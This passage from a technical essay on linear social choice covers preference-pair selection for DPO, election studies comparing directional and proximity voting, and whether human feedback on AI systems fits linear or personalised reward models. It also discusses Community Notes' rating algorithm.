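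### Spending a labelling budget

Generating a response costs less than paying someone to judge it, so a developer can generate many responses and choose which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) works out the best choice for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

With n labels, the trained model falls short of the best one by an amount that grows and shrinks with

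tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n.

In the linear case, Σ measures how much the chosen difference vectors vary in each direction, and I measures how much the model's behaviour depends on each direction. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. Suppose there are two independent features, the first nine times as important as the second, and the total variation is fixed at one. Equal coverage gives 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. The best split is three to one, which gives 16, so it needs 20% fewer labels for the same quality. Near-duplicate responses make Σ small, which increases the number of labels needed. If all the responses are alike in some direction, no number of labels is enough to estimate that direction's weight.

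*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a different criterion, *D-optimal design*, as particularly popular. It maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which in this example gives both features equal coverage. Changing the units of the features doesn't change which design is D-optimal, so there is no need to decide which coordinates are natural. The criterion also doesn't take into account what the reward will be used for.

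Han and colleagues tested their design on simulated data with 12 features, 200 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. It reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with an earlier optimal design method called Dope, and by 58–61% compared with a one-batch version of *ActiveDPO* (2025), which uses the language model to choose comparisons. They also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4.1 picked the responses of models trained on pairs the design chose more often than those of models trained on arbitrary pairs. But arbitrary pairs are a weak baseline, and the design was compared with Dope and ActiveDPO only on simulated data.

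These methods assume one true reward and treat disagreement between voters as noise. If voters have different rewards, choosing pairs for efficiency also changes the outcome. Choosing pairs that cover one feature more than another shifts the fit to a different compromise between the voters, as the stretched circle did earlier, and more labels won't reverse the shift.

### How many comparisons does Pareto optimality need?

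Hollender and Kraiczy prove PO when voters compare every direction, and leave the question of how many comparisons are needed in practice to future work. When there are fewer voters than features, no finite number of comparisons is enough for exact PO over all directions. For example, with three principles as voters and 768 features, θ has to be a combination of the three principles' vectors, but random sampling will almost always put it slightly outside the three-dimensional space they span. Some direction that all three principles barely prefer then gets a negative reward.

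An approximate version is achievable. If difference vectors have length one, an estimate within ε of the average voter correctly ranks every unanimous preference whose average reward gap is more than ε. The bound from Ge and colleagues then implies that, with 768 features and error-free answers, 120,000 random comparisons are enough to correctly rank unanimous preferences with gaps of more than about 0.1. Covering gaps as small as the typical 0.036 takes more than 900,000 comparisons.

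A developer who cares about one particular pair needs far fewer answers. If the pair's average gap is m, about 6/m² answers give a 97.5% chance of ranking it correctly, or about 600 answers for a gap of 0.1 and 4,600 for a gap of 0.036. These figures are for the averaging estimator. The Bradley–Terry fit approaches the same direction as data accumulate, but its finite-sample error may differ.

### When some comparisons matter more

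Hollender and Kraiczy ask when a developer is justified in changing how often each kind of comparison occurs. If a model will mostly face choices that are already common in the data, balancing the directions makes the reward less accurate on those choices to improve it on choices that may never come up. But a rare comparison can matter most, such as one about whether to give a dangerous answer. Han and colleagues' importance matrix doesn't capture this, because it measures how the model's behaviour changes and not how much harm a change would do.

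When the voters are a few written principles, the developer can avoid most of this trade-off. A language model can judge as many pairs as needed under each principle separately, which gives an estimate of each principle's vector. The developer can then require θ to be a sum of those vectors with non-negative weights, and use the comparisons only to choose the weights. Any such sum satisfies PO over all directions, however lopsided the data, so the developer can choose comparisons that match actual use. The guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated vectors are. It isn't available for anonymous annotators, because the developer never learns their individual vectors.

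## Do people in real elections vote as the linear model says?

Political scientists have tested the linear model for decades under the name *directional voting*. *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting* (Rabinowitz and Macdonald, 1989) assumes that most people don't have an exact policy in mind, only a vague preference for one direction, which some feel more intensely than others. On a single issue with the neutral point at 0, a voter at v gets utility vc from a party at c. With several issues, the products add up to the inner product ⟨v, c⟩, so the party's position is its candidate vector.

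The rival theory is *proximity voting*, which Anthony Downs made standard in 1957. Its voters are the ideal-point voters described earlier, with utility −(v − c)², so they prefer the closest party. The two theories make different predictions for a mildly right-wing voter at +1 choosing between parties at +1 and +4.

| Theory | Utility of the party at +1 | Utility of the party at +4 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
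| Directional | 1 | 4 | +4 |
| Proximity | 0 | −9 | +1 |

Tomz and Van Houweling (2008), in *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice*, prove that with two candidates the theories disagree exactly when the voter is between the neutral point and the candidates' midpoint. With parties at +1 and +4, the midpoint is 2.5. Under both theories, a voter at +3 picks the party at +4 and a voter at −1 picks the party at +1.

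Rabinowitz and Macdonald add a "region of acceptability" to stop directional voters from wanting ever more extreme parties. A party outside this region loses support from everyone. *A Unified Theory of Voting* (1999) points out that they give no rule for deciding which parties are outside it. This makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that an unpopular extreme party was outside the region.

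### Why ordinary surveys couldn't settle it

The original test, in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, used the American National Election Study and favoured the directional theory. More than 25 articles followed over the next ten years, with conflicting results. Lewis and King (1999), in *No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting*, traced the conflict to the researchers' statistical assumptions. They wrote both theories as special cases of one formula:

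U = α − β_v v² − β_c c² + 2β₂vc.

The directional theory sets β_v and β_c to zero, while the proximity theory makes all three β's equal. Since the v² term doesn't affect rankings, the two theories' rankings differ only because of β_c, the weight on the party's squared position. That squared position is the extra feature that turned ideal-point voters into linear ones.

Lewis and King fitted the formula to a 1989 Norwegian survey in which people rated seven parties from 0 to 100 and placed themselves and the parties on six issue scales. For the left–right scale, β_c was 0.32 and β₂ was 0.64. These values are halfway between the two theories, and under them a voter's favourite party would be twice as far from the neutral point as the voter. Our voter at +1 would like a party at +2 best, but would choose a party at +1 over one at +4.

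Each side then corrected a different flaw in the data. Rabinowitz, Macdonald and their colleague Ola Listhaug gave each party one position, the average of all respondents' placements, and added a constant for each party to cover things like scandals. But the constant also absorbs c², which makes β_c impossible to estimate. The directional theory then explained 36% of the variation in ratings and the proximity theory 29%. Anders Westholm, who defended the proximity theory, instead gave each voter a constant, because two people who like a party equally may rate it 70 and 50. This constant absorbs v², and with it the proximity theory explained 47% of the variation and the directional theory 43%.

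Westholm's comparison is more relevant to the linear model, because proximity lost the first comparison due to its v² term, which doesn't affect anyone's ranking. However, the first camp's worry was reasonable, since parties do differ in general popularity. Once each party has its own constant, the two theories allow exactly the same rankings of the parties in that election. Merrill and Grofman (1997), in *Symposium. The Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, found no significant difference between the theories at predicting votes instead of ratings.

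Surveys also contain few useful cases. Tomz and Van Houweling counted 196 arrangements of a voter and candidates on the usual seven-point scale, and only two gave a strong test.

### Experiments that separate the theories

Tomz and Van Houweling solved this by inventing the candidates. They asked a representative sample of American adults to place themselves on a health care scale from −5 to 5. Each person then saw two candidates, called A and B, whose positions were chosen so that the theories would predict different votes as often as possible. Afterwards, respondents said where they thought current government policy was.

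The researchers needed that last answer to test a third theory, *discounting*, in which voters expect a politician to move policy only part of the way from the status quo Q to the promised position c. Each voter expects the policy αQ + (1 − α)c and picks the candidate whose expected policy is closest to their own position.

The experiment produced 1,045 informative choices. In the table, the "second candidate" is the one that proximity voters reject.

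| Who should choose the second candidate | Respondents | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 464 | 15.5% |
| Directional voters only | 261 | 25.7% |
| Directional and discounting voters | 320 | 44.7% |

The first row measures mistakes. If everyone makes mistakes at that rate, the share of directional voters is

(0.257 − 0.155) / (1 − 2 × 0.155) = 14.7%.

The same calculation with the last two rows gives 27.6% discounters, which leaves 57.7% proximity voters. On this evidence, the pure linear model describes about one voter in seven.

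That figure may be too pessimistic, because discounters are closer to linear voters than the labels suggest. Put the status quo at 0, expand the discounter's utility −(v − (1 − α)c)², drop the v² term and divide by 1 − α. The result is

2vc − (1 − α)c².

So discounting reduces the weight on c². A voter with α = 0 is a proximity voter, and as α approaches one the voter becomes a directional voter whose neutral point is the status quo. The voter at +1 switches from the party at +1 to the party at +4 once α passes 0.6. Someone who cares only about outcomes but expects politicians to achieve very little will vote almost linearly. This helps explain why Adams, Bishin and Dow (2004), in *Representation in Congressional Campaigns*, found evidence in US Senate elections for "discounting/directional" voting over proximity voting but could not tell discounting from directional voting. But Tomz and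 Van Houweling's test counts anyone with α above about 0.1 as a discounter, so many of their discounters may be nearly proximity voters.

The shares also varied between groups. Directional voters made up 25.2% of strong partisans and 2.9% of independents. They made up 18.6% of people without a college degree and 8.5% of those with one.

These numbers come from one issue and from candidates with no party, face or record. They may also depend on how researchers describe the scale. *Issue Scales, Information Cues, and the Proximity and Directional Models* (Banda and Kropko, 2018) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to vote directionally when they understood the scale as degrees of intensity for one side, and by proximity when they understood it as a range of policies. If the numbers do depend on the description, there is no single correct share of linear voters, even within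 one electorate.

Some behaviour fits neither directional nor proximity theory. Bølstad and Dinas (2016), in *A Categorization Theory of Spatial Voting*, argue that voters sort parties into "our side" and "their side", so support jumps at the centre. Pickup, Kimbrough and de Rooij (2023), in *Crossing the Line*, tested this by showing people a party half a point to the left or right of the centre on a 100-point scale. Under either theory, moving a party by one point should hardly matter. But when the party was just across the centre from them, people rated their likelihood of voting for it, out of 100, 3.3 points lower in Britain and 5.6 points lower in the United States. The linear model can represent this jump with one more feature, equal to 1 for parties on the right and −1 for parties on the left. The jump is small compared with everything else that affects votes.

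### Votes in many countries

Later studies returned to ordinary surveys but kept only the voters for whom the two theories predicted different parties. *Proximity and directional theory compared* (Fazekas and Méder, 2013) used a 2009 survey of 27 European countries, with a single left–right scale. Only 27.6% of voters, mostly moderates, met this condition. Among them, proximity did clearly better in fifteen countries and directional voting in four (Cyprus, Lithuania, Malta and Spain), while the other eight were close.

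The directional model explained votes better where parties were further apart. Fazekas and Méder warn that this may not be evidence of how voters think. In polarised countries the big parties are often also the most extreme, so anyone who votes for a big party looks like a directional voter.

*Conditions of proximity and directional voting* (Tiemann 2022) examined 49,009 voters in 108 parliamentary elections who had chosen either the proximity favourite or the directional favourite, but not a party that was both. Of these voters, 63.1% chose the proximity favourite and 36.9% the directional favourite. The directional share is larger than in the American experiment, but Tiemann had no separate category for discounters, some of whom presumably count as directional here.

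A single left–right feature fails to predict many people's votes, whichever formula uses it. In Tiemann's data, 75.4% of voters chose a party that at least one theory predicted. In Fazekas and Méder's, the average was only about 40%, ranging from 17% in Slovenia to 71% in Malta. Part of the gap probably comes from how the studies measured party positions. Tiemann used each respondent's own placement of the parties, and people tend to place a party they already like close to themselves. Fazekas and Méder used average placements, which avoids this problem but ignores real differences in where voters think the parties stand.

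### Legislators

Legislators cast hundreds of public votes, so researchers can estimate their positions much more precisely than those of ordinary voters. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, start from proximity. A legislator with ideal point x compares a bill at b with the status quo at q. The bill's advantage is

‖x − q‖² − ‖x − b‖² = 2⟨x, b − q⟩ − (‖b‖² − ‖q‖²).

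With normally distributed noise, the probability of a yes vote is Φ(⟨β, x⟩ − α), where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The vector β points in the direction of b − q, and the constant α depends on the squared lengths of b and q. For example, if the status quo is at 0 and the bill is at 2, the bill's advantage is 4x − 4, so a legislator at 1 is undecided and those further right are more likely to vote yes than no.

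The constant separates this from the pure linear model. Without it, the boundary between yes and no always passes through the neutral point, so on one dimension the same two blocs would oppose each other in every vote. Suppose four legislators sit at −2, −1, 1 and 2, and only the one at 2 votes yes. Without a constant, that result would have to count as partly a mistake. With one, the boundary can fall at 1.5, between the yes vote and the three no votes.

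But a good fit can't show that legislators care about distance. The same formula describes a directional legislator who also responds to something everyone values, such as a bill's low cost, with α measuring that shared value. Roll calls therefore support an inner product plus a constant, but they don't show where the constant comes from.

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known model of this kind, NOMINATE, in the 1980s. It replaces the squared distance with a bell-shaped utility, which does not move the boundary between yes and no votes. In *Congress: A Political-Economic History of Roll Call Voting* (1997), they found that a one-dimensional model correctly classified about 83% of individual votes in the US Congress from 1789 to 1985. A second dimension raised this to about 85% and helped most when an issue such as civil rights divided the parties internally.

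The baseline for these percentages is to predict that every legislator votes with the majority, which is right 67% of the time if the average vote is two to one. The first dimension removes about half of the remaining errors, which is still impressive for one number per legislator. Legislators may nonetheless care about more than one thing, because party leaders influence which bills come to a vote and press their members to vote together, and both practices make votes look one-dimensional.

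### Ranked ballots

A ranked ballot gives several comparisons instead of the one given by a yes-or-no vote. In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections* (2012), Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann compared statistical models of how ballots arise, using three-candidate elections, most of them taken from larger elections run by Britain's Electoral Reform Society. A spatial model, with voters' ideal points normally distributed around a centre, matched the observed numbers of each ranking much better than the usual alternatives, such as *impartial culture*, in which every ranking is equally likely.

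Their model uses distance, but it supports the linear model equally well. Any three candidates that aren't on one line lie on a circle. If we put the neutral point at the circle's centre, all three candidate vectors have the same length, so distance and inner product give the same ranking, as they do for embeddings of length one. With three candidates, the choice between proximity and linear voting is therefore only a choice of neutral point. We also can't tell the number of dimensions from these elections, because a plane is always enough for three candidates.

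The model also implies that majority cycles can't occur in a very large electorate if ideal points are normally distributed. The voter vectors measured from the new neutral point are then normally distributed too, so the majority agrees with the mean voter on every comparison, as explained in the section on the average voter. Cycles can arise only by chance in smaller electorates, or because real voters depart from the model.

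Cycles do turn out to be rare, but the estimates vary with the kind of election:

| Data | Elections | Share with a cycle or no majority winner |
|---|---|---|
| Three-candidate contests from Electoral Reform Society ballots (Tideman and Plassmann) | 883 | 0.7% |
| American ranked-choice elections for public office, 2004–2022 (Graham-Squire and McCune) | 182 | 0.5% |
| Elections collected from earlier studies of cycles (Van Deemen, 2014) | 265 | 9.4% |
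| Impartial culture with three candidates and many voters | theoretical | 8.8% |

The third row's apparent match with impartial culture is weak evidence for it, because the collection mixes small committees with national electorates and includes contests with different numbers of candidates. Researchers are also more likely to write about an election if it contains a cycle. The single case in the second row is a 2021 council race in Minneapolis.

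Majority cycles are rare, so a majority ranking usually exists and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) can apply. Their rarity is weak evidence for the linear model, since any strong agreement among voters also prevents cycles. Even without a cycle, the majority ranking can be infeasible, as with the Centre party, and PMC then requires nothing.

Elections with more candidates provide some evidence about dimension. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, checked whether ballots from two elections were *single-peaked*. On one axis, this means that if candidate B is between a voter's favourite and candidate A, the voter ranks B above A. Both linear and proximity voters do this in one dimension. The ballots were far from single-peaked on any one axis but nearly single-peaked on two, so one dimension is too few for these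 voters under either theory. The close fit on two axes is less informative, because ballots can be single-peaked even when utility is neither an inner product nor a distance.

### What the model leaves out

Extra features can capture some of what positions miss. Political scientists call a quality that all voters want, such as honesty or competence, *valence*. Suppose a voter at +1 chooses between an ordinary candidate at +1 and a candidate at −1 whose competence is worth 3 points to everyone. The rewards are 1 and −1 + 3 = 2, so the voter prefers the candidate on the other side. If competence is a feature, this voter is still linear, with vector (1, 1). But nobody has a good measure of competence. Giving each candidate a constant instead fits past votes but can't predict how voters will treat a new candidate. Valence is also where Pareto optimality (PO) is most likely to matter in an election,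 because large electorates rarely agree on policy but may well agree on which of two similar candidates is more honest.

Party loyalty could also be a feature, with one indicator for each party and a different weight for each voter. Loyalty is a strong influence, but *Proximity voting in the 2010 U.S. House elections* (Simas, 2013) placed voters and candidates on a common scale and found that relative distance still played a significant role alongside partisanship and incumbency. The size of the effect depended on the voter's party attachment and the type of candidate. Loyalty is a bigger problem for measurement than for the model. If supporters misreport where their party stands, candidate vectors estimated from their reports depend on the votes they are supposed to explain.

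Incomplete ballots are common. Burnett and Kogan (2015) studied more than 600,000 ballots from four American local elections that used instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes in each round. So many ballots ran out of ranked candidates that none of the four winners received a majority of all votes cast. The linear model can still use a short ballot because it needs only comparisons between candidates. If leaving a candidate off means ranking them last, a voter who ranks only one candidate has placed that candidate above all the others. But the ballot contains no comparisons among the unranked candidates, and if voters with certain views rank fewer candidates, those views have less influence on the fitted model.

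Abstention removes all of a voter's comparisons, and voters don't abstain at random. According to Stanford News' *When political parties fail to show ideological differences*, the Stanford researcher Toni Rodon found that centrists in European elections are more likely to stay home when the parties look alike. The linear model gives a possible reason. The reward gap between two parties is small when their difference vector is short, and smaller still for a voter close to the neutral point. Abstention can change the group's reward considerably even if nobody changes their mind. If half the citizens are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), the average voter is at 45 degrees. If half of the second group stays home, the average of those who vote is at 27 degrees.

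Strategic voting seems to change few votes. Someone whose favourite has no chance may vote for whichever of the two leading candidates they prefer, and a researcher would then infer the wrong vector. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) estimated from Japanese general elections that between 63% and 85% of voters were strategic, meaning that they considered their chances of affecting the result. But only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite, because for most people the favourite was also the best strategic choice. That share could be higher in elections with more viable parties.

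Finally, the model treats candidate vectors as given, while real candidates choose their positions to win votes. The best position differs under the three theories, as Tomz and Van Houweling explain. If voters care about proximity, a candidate should move to the median voter. If they discount, the candidate should stand on the far side of the median from the status quo. If they are directional, the best position is near the extreme. Actual candidates who go to extremes seem to lose support. In *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2024) presented hypothetical candidates with randomly varied traits to about 2,000 people in the United States and 2,000 in Israel. On average, extremity reduced a candidate's support by 16 percentage points, even among voters of the candidate's own party. A linear reward without a region of acceptability can't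 produce a penalty on both sides of an issue unless extremity itself is a feature.

Strategic positioning also makes election data lopsided in the way described earlier. When the main parties compete on taxes and agree on everything else, every difference vector points along the tax axis, so collecting more ballots doesn't help estimate how voters weigh the other issues. If a new party campaigns on one of those issues, a reward fitted to the old votes is of little use for predicting its support.

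## Does human feedback on AI systems fit the linear model?

The linear model looks easier to apply to AI feedback than to elections, because AI developers can compute an embedding for every response, while election researchers have to guess which features voters care about and where each candidate stands on them. The model still assumes that responses have useful vectors, that each person's preferences are linear in those vectors, and that one linear reward can serve everyone. Any of these assumptions can fail on its own. For example, a developer could have excellent embeddings and users whose preferences are perfectly linear, but who disagree so much that no single reward suits them all.

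### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a language model stores a concept as a direction in its internal vectors, so that texts with more of the concept lie further along it. Park, Choe and Veitch made this precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). If the hypothesis holds for a concept, the difference vectors between pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen", all point the same way. They found this pattern in the model Llama 2 for most of the concepts they tried, simple ones such as gender, verb tense and language.

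Later work extended the method to more complicated traits. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) averaged a model's internal vectors over responses that showed a trait such as sycophancy, then subtracted the average over responses that didn't. Adding the resulting vector during generation made the model more sycophantic. But *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels and colleagues) showed that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent. A voter whose reward is linear in the circle's two coordinates can still rank any day first, because no point on a circle is an average of the others.

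More seriously, the direction depends on the source of the examples. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, gave two language models the same prompts, asking for pairs of responses that differ in one concept, and computed a concept vector from each model's pairs. The last column below comes from applying the angle rule for uniform data to the two vectors, treating them as two voters.

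| Concept | Cosine between the two vectors | Angle | Comparisons on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 | 18° | 10% |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 22° | 12% |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 34° | 19% |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 39° | 22% |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 41° | 23% |
| Repetition | −0.25 | 104° | 58% |

A shortage of examples can't explain these gaps, because vectors from two halves of the same model's pairs had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99. For repetition, both sets of examples looked correct on inspection, yet the angle between their vectors is slightly more than 90 degrees. A developer who wants a voter called "avoid repetition" therefore has to choose between two voters that disagree more often than they agree.

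Even so, linear rewards predict human choices about as well as more flexible ones. On PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, Eldagla and colleagues' shared linear reward correctly predicted the preferred response in 63.3% of held-out pairs. On its own version of PRISM, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 63.3% for a fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% for one with 70 billion. The two test sets differ, but the figures give no sign that linearity limits accuracy.

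This partly reflects how developers make reward models. Eldagla and colleagues took their embedding from a model already trained to predict human preferences. Such a model usually computes its score as a linear function of its last internal vector, so training adjusts the embedding to make preferences as linear in it as possible.

### One vector per person

In 2025 three groups independently proposed the same model of a person's reward,

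r(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩,

where φ(x) is a short list of features learned from many people's comparisons and w is that person's own voter vector. Once the features are fixed, fitting w for a new person is an ordinary logistic regression with few unknowns, so a few answers may be enough.

Linearity in *learned* features is a weak assumption on its own. With 1,000 people, a developer could make each person's reward a feature, and every reward would then be linear in the 1,000 features, whatever people's preferences were. The assumption is substantive only if a few features can represent the rewards of many people, including people who weren't in the training data.

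| Method | Features | Answers from a new person | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorisation (PReF) | about 6 | 10–20 | simulated, plus 28 volunteers |
| Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe) | 2–50 | 4, 9 or 50, depending on the dataset | simulated and real |
| Reward-feature model (RFM) | 32 | 10–30 | simulated |

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested its method, PReF, on 84 users played by a language model, each with two traits such as preferring concise or formal answers. PReF chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the person's vector as much as possible, and 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a test with PRISM's prompts and users, accuracy improved little beyond six features. A language model supplied most of the preferences in that test, because different people hardly ever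 judge the same pair in the original data.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After ten answers from a new user, their reward-feature model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Nonlinear personal models did poorly, and so did two large language models that were given the ten answers in their prompts.

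The nonlinear models probably had too many parameters to fit from ten answers, as Barreto and colleagues say. This result shows that a linear model learns people's preferences from less data if those preferences are linear. It can't show that they are linear, because the simulated users were built to have linear preferences.

In another comparison, which matters more for real systems, they took a reward model trained on everyone's pooled answers, kept its features, and fitted only the last layer to each user. This did no better than using the same reward for everyone. Pooled training is unlikely to keep a feature that half the users like and half dislike, because it doesn't help predict the pooled answers. An embedding from an ordinary reward model may therefore lack the features on which people differ.

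### What happened with real raters

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result on real ratings. It split 1,286 PRISM participants into two equal groups, learned the features from one group, and fitted a new vector to each person in the other. With fewer than four training examples per person on average, it correctly predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward.

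Later attempts did not reproduce this gain. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the released code, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could therefore tell the two apart by their punctuation. The code reached about 98% accuracy on held-out pairs with the error and about 59% without it, no better than the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected their published numbers. It is unclear how much the error added to the 71%, since 71% is far below 98%.

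In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran the same methods with a different language model. They compared LoRe with PAL, in which each person has an ideal point as in proximity voting, and with VPL, which feeds a learned code for each person into a nonlinear reward. They also proposed VRF, which keeps linear weights but represents each person by a probability distribution instead of a single point.

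| Data | Raters | Shared reward | LoRe | PAL | VPL | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | simulated | 90.4% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 95.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 150 comparisons per person | real | 60.9% | 61.7% | 61.2% | 57.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | real | 60.1% | 60.0% | 60.8% | 59.2% | 61.8% |

The linear, ideal-point and nonlinear models are all within three percentage points of one another on PRISM, so we can't tell from these ratings which one describes people best. The directional and proximity theories were hard to distinguish in elections because there were too few informative cases, and the same seems true here.

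VRF beats the shared reward by 4.9 points with simulated users but by only 1.7 on PRISM. Some of that gain may not come from personalisation, because VRF also changes the loss to give less weight to comparisons on which its features disagree. When Lee and colleagues restored the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM dropped to 58.2%, below that of the shared reward.

The loss figures also show how overconfident a shared reward can be. On held-out pairs from PRISM, the shared reward ranked 60% correctly, but its average Bradley–Terry loss, which developers minimise, was 0.686. That is only slightly below the loss from giving every response a reward of zero, which is log 2, or 0.693. VRF's loss was 0.635.

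### Is there anything personal to find?

A stricter test is whether a vector fitted to one person predicts that person's choices better than the shared vector does. Eldagla and colleagues write each person's vector as a shared part plus a personal deviation. They fitted this model to the choices of 200 people from Community Alignment, a five-country dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The full model predicted about 67% of held-out pairs correctly. Setting the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

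Replacing a person's vector with someone else's also made almost no difference on Community Alignment or PRISM. Looking only at the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons did not help either. Fitting a deviation for a new person from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because the deviation mostly captured noise.

A null result like this could mean that the method is too weak. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted disagreement in the PRISM data by dividing people into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction and altering the difference vectors to match. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect a strong disagreement from as few answers as PRISM has. It could still miss a weaker disagreement, or one that involves only a few people.

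The planted disagreement was also already a direction in the embedding. The test can't detect preferences about features that the embedding lacks, and Barreto and colleagues' experiment suggests that an embedding trained on pooled answers may lack such features. Lee and colleagues retrained the whole language model, which lets new features form, and found a small gain. That fits this explanation, but they also changed the loss, which could account for the gain too.

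The best evidence from real people for personal vectors is PReF's trial with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to fit their vector, then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o answer and a version adapted to the vector. They chose the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But the trial didn't compare it with an answer adapted to another volunteer. If most people like slightly shorter answers than GPT-4o gives, for example, the adapted version would win just by matching that shared preference.

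People may still differ widely, even though no useful personal vectors were found in these datasets. The features may not capture those differences, or 15 answers may be too few to reveal them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, found that even the best model it tried scored below 76% in every domain.

### Community Notes

A system in daily use fits vectors to raters without asking one reward to please everyone. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users attach corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. A rating counts as 1 if the rater finds the note helpful, 0.5 if somewhat helpful and 0 if not. The core of the published algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

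μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is a constant shared by all ratings, i_u measures how generous the user is, and i_n is the note's own constant. In the core model, the vectors f_u and f_n have one entry each, which in American data largely follows the political left–right divide. The algorithm fits all these numbers to the observed ratings and penalizes large constants more heavily than large vectors, so it attributes ratings to political agreement where it can. The note's score is i_n, which captures what remains, and a note counts as helpful once i_n reaches about 0.4.

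Suppose 80% of raters are in one camp, with f_u = 1, and 20% are in the other, with f_u = −1. We can leave out μ and the users' constants because they don't affect the comparison between notes.

| Note | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Average rating | Note's constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Averaging puts P first because the larger camp likes it. The constant puts Q first because both camps find it useful. P has a political component of f_n = 0.4, which explains why the camps rate it differently.

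This is still linear social choice, with the note's constant as an extra feature that plays the same role as valence in elections. P becomes (0.4, 0.5) and Q becomes (0, 0.7), while the raters are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The unscaled average of the raters is (0.6, 1), which reproduces the average ratings. Community Notes instead uses the reward (0, 1), which gives the political feature no weight.

The reward (0, 1) is half the sum of the two rater vectors, so it satisfies Pareto optimality (PO). It violates pairwise majority consistency (PMC), because 80% of raters prefer P. This violation is intentional, since the majority camp alone shouldn't decide which corrections appear.

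The PO guarantee depends on zero lying between the camps. If the raters were at (0.6, 1) and (1, 1), all of them would prefer P, but the score would still rank Q first. The ratings alone can't determine where zero is. Subtracting 0.6 from every f_u and adding 0.6 × f_n to each note's constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but P's constant becomes 0.74, which equals its average rating. The choice between these two descriptions depends only on the penalties, so a very lopsided set of raters could move the score back towards a plain average.

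RLHF developers can't easily copy the method. It requires a record of who gave each rating, and many people have to rate the same note. In PRISM, people wrote their own prompts, so almost nobody rated anyone else's responses. A developer could instead estimate the shared and disputed parts from features of the responses, but this works only if the embedding includes the disputed features.

### Answers that no vector can produce

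The linear model also assumes that no person's preferences form a cycle. A person who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C has no voter vector, because the three difference vectors add up to zero. Most feedback data can't show how common such cycles are. In PRISM, for example, people pick one response from a short list, and the comparisons pair the chosen response with each of the others. A cycle can't appear because it would need a comparison between two rejected responses.

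Where cycles do appear, they may be mistakes. Suppose a rater has a consistent ranking of three responses but gives the right answer on each pair only with probability p. The chance that the three answers form a cycle is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

With p = 0.84, rater error alone would produce cycles in 13% of triples. Cycles would therefore be evidence against linear preferences only if they were much more common than the rater's error rate predicts.

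The figure of 0.84 is derived from how often annotators agreed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If they all had the same preferences and every disagreement were a mistake, each would be right 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. If they made no mistakes, the 27% disagreement would come entirely from different preferences. Only asking the same person the same question twice can separate mistakes from differences in preference. Either way, the raters' consistency is higher than the 60–67% accuracy of the rewards above, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap, although the tasks differ.

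Preferences also depend on context. The linear model can handle some of this because a candidate is a prompt together with a response. A person who wants short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones fits the model if the embedding has a length feature for each type of question. The model can't handle a person whose preferences change with their mood or with what they just saw. For this reason, *P-GenRM* replaces the fixed vector with a language model that infers the person's criteria in each situation.

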